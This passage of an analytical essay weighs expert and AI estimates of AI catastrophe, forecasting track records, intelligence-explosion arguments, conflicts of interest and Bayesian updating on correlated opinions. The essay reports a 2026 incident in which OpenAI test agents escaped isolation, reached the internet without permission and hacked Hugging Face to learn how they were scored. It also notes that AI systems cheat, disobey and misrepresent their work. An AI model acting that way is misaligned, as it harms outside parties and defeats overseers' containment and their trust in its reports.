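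These people were answering different questions. AI Impacts would count a permanent takeover by machines that killed nobody, but LEAP would not. Only LEAP would count a plague that killed a billion people if humanity then recovered. Extinction alone has to be less likely than the range of outcomes that either survey counts. Some surveys include much smaller losses. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

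Claims can also grow when other people repeat them. FRI writes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction. In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That estimate included harm done by people and governments, and it covered catastrophes short of extinction.

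Even a single expert's estimate may vary. The same work gives 50% as the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him calling 10% "not unreasonable" in a recent interview and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Predictions that came too late or too early

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median LEAP expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated scores on three earlier tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.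 Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have kept bringing forward the date when they expect machines to outperform people at every task, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one.

Other predictions came too early. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a machine far cleverer than any human would more likely than not exist before 2000. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would obviously read scans better than radiologists within five years. Ten years later hospitals still train them. The leaders of AI companies also expect far more than most specialists do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

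Two forecasts of AI progress differ so much that at least one is probably very wrong. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century at all.

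The underestimates are a good reason not to dismiss a claim about what AI will soon be able to do just because it sounds extravagant, but they are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the LEAP experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. So a listener who trusts the panel about catastrophe but thinks it far too cautious about progress should raise her estimate from 5% to about 10%. To reach 50%, she would also have to disagree with the panel about what powerful AI would do, and no benchmark has tested anyone's predictions about that.

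AI systems now make forecasts too, and they have the same problem, since a model that predicts elections well hasn't shown that it can predict the end of civilisation. An AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's benchmark in July 2026. FRI then asked four leading models about the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their median probability of one caused by AI by 2050 was 6%, three times the LEAP experts' figure, and the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how their performance declines on other kinds.

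### Faster research and weaker control

An argument that shows its steps is more useful than a survey of conclusions, because a listener can check the steps. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent argument of this kind. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

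In the proposed feedback loop, better AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, a number called r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement then adds more than enough research labour to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and fades if r is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI took over all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

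Other obstacles may well hinder an explosion driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues say the limited data would rule one out if experiments need computing power in proportion to the size of the largest models, and nobody knows whether they do. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Their claims are also much more modest than some of the individual warnings. They call the effects on society uncertain, describe extinction as the extreme end of a range of outcomes and ask for "serious further attention". Their evidence is strongest on the speed of research and weakest on whether fast research would end in disaster.

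An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about whether companies can control their AI agents. OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them. Someone who had assumed that a leading company could keep its agents confined should now be less sure. But agents that cheat on a test are far less dangerous than agents that could kill everyone, and companies can learn from a failure they survive. The attack has no bearing on whether 10^24 people might live in the future.

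### Who gains from a warning

A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also calling it extremely powerful, which may impress investors. Harford says people often make predictions to get attention or build a reputation, and he thinks the AI companies have drawn attention away from other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

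Some people who warn about AI have given something up to do so. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his assurance that "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation is better evidence than this assurance, which someone performing a stunt would also give. If a researcher is four times as likely to give up such a job when the danger is real than when it isn't, the resignation provides two bits of evidence that the danger is real.

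Other people have warned while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He called this a personal view and, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, said the risk from today's models is low. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that such estimates rest on different assumptions. Irving set no deadline in the interview it cites, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology.

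Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts, and safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her, since a laboratory pays her salary. People who already feared AI were also more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so their fear may have come before any inside knowledge.

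Amodei's motives are harder to judge. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, called on the AI industry to slow down. A company that slows down alone falls behind, but it may lose nothing if it persuades its rivals to slow down too. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate this problem and could simply stop. Kommersant's *Politico*, an article about an American opinion poll, reports Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue models could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This claim is far smaller than one about extinction, and by late 2027 everyone will be able to see whether he was right about the timing.

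Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require AI companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Some of the co-writers work at two companies that the rule would cover. That counts against reading the paper as an advertisement, though the rule could also favor large companies, which can handle paperwork that would burden smaller rivals. Bengio and Hinton, who also signed the paper, work at universities and non-profit institutes.

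People who reassure the public also have interests. Chip makers, investors and companies that sell AI would lose money in a long pause. A listener can reasonably give less weight to unsupported opinions from anyone with such interests, on either side, but those interests don't affect whether r is above 1.

### Can anyone justify a number?

Some critics think no estimate of this kind should influence governments. In October 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor republished a 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* because they think today's numbers are no more rigorous. They see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic.

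One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. That works for asteroids, which obey known physics, but AI has no comparable theory. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing a guess as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. They add that a government has to justify its actions to the people they burden, so a company that must stop releasing its models openly is entitled to a better reason than a number it can reasonably reject.

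Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and Narayanan advises the forecasting project LEAP. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient over policies that assume superintelligence is imminent.

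Their objection is good, but it applies to low numbers too. Nobody has validated the sceptical group's 0.12% any more than the concerned group's 20%, so a minister can't use the lower figure to show that the danger is negligible, and she still has to decide what to do. A reader of Hanania's essay argued that risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same response, which is to reduce them. The difference between 0.12% and 20%, a factor of about 170, could decide whether an expensive policy is worthwhile. It matters much less for a cheap one, such as requiring companies to report incidents.

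Forecasts about smaller disasters may eventually help because, unlike a correct forecast of extinction, they can be scored afterwards. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. How much these forecasts reveal about extinction depends on whether smaller disasters and extinction have the same causes.

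Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt an earlier step in the argument. Both have long maintained that language models don't reliably understand the world and that making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. Many researchers share part of this view. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 52% thought human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough and another 22% thought it already exists. Chan and colleagues concede that current systems cheat, disobey and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

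But the list of things these systems can't do has been shrinking quickly. In 2023 they could complete research tasks that take a person seconds, and the best now complete some that take hours or days. Even if LeCun is right about language models, someone may find another method that works, so his doubts are a better reason to expect powerful AI later than to expect it never. He left Meta to found a company that is looking for such a method, which also means he gains if investors lose faith in language models. He has also argued that engineers can build powerful AI with limits on what it pursues. That addresses the worry about control more directly, but nobody has yet shown it working in a machine as capable as the ones people fear.

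### An update from a sceptical prior

Suppose a woman starts from the sceptical group's estimate of a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, or odds of about 832 to one against. Ten AI researchers then tell her they are seriously worried. She might think each of them is two or three times as likely to say this if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Larger ratios would be hard to defend, because many people in the field would be worried either way.

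If the ten opinions were independent, she would multiply the ratios. Ten twos make 1,024, so her new probability is

1,024 / (1,024 + 832) ≈ 55%

With ratios of three, it is over 98%. Either way, ten conversations would have turned a firm sceptic into a believer.

But the researchers have read the same papers and worked at the same few companies, so if one of them is wrong, the others are probably wrong in the same way. Let ρ be the correlation between any two researchers' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. If n researchers are equally reliable, give the same answer and make normally distributed errors, together they are worth

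n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent researchers. To allow for the overlap, she raises the ratio for one researcher to this power instead of to the tenth.

| Correlation ρ | Independent opinions the ten are worth | Her probability with a ratio of 2 each | Her probability with a ratio of 3 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 55% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 4.4% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.42% | 0.88% |
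| 1 | 1 | 0.24% | 0.36% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the effect of asking more people. At a correlation of 0.5, asking more people hardly helps, because any number of researchers provide less evidence than two independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be near zero among people who cite one another.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. If each answer counted as one independent bit of evidence, the total would exceed the 226 bits Yudkowsky needed to establish that he was an early human. But Kauk says the answers aren't independent judgements and probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts.

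The woman should also count the researchers who aren't worried. If three of the ten had each reassured her enough to halve the odds, the combined ratio for independent opinions would be 2^4, or 16, and her probability would be 1.9% instead of 55%.

She can combine the researchers' opinions with direct evidence. Suppose she thinks the rapid automation of AI research and the escape of OpenAI's agents are, taken together, ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. With a correlation of 0.5, her probability rises to about 4% or 8%, depending on the ratio she uses for each researcher. These figures are probably too high because the researchers were partly reacting to the same events, so she would be counting those events twice. The sceptical group had spent a long time listening to worried experts, so its 0.12% may already account for some of what the ten researchers told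 her.

She can take the danger seriously without abandoning the sceptical prior. If the catastrophe has a 0.12% chance of happening and would kill everyone now alive, the action in the worked example saves 9,600 living people in expectation. It then saves more lives per dollar than bednets as long as it costs less than about $38 million. If the risk is 4%, that limit rises to about $1.3 billion.
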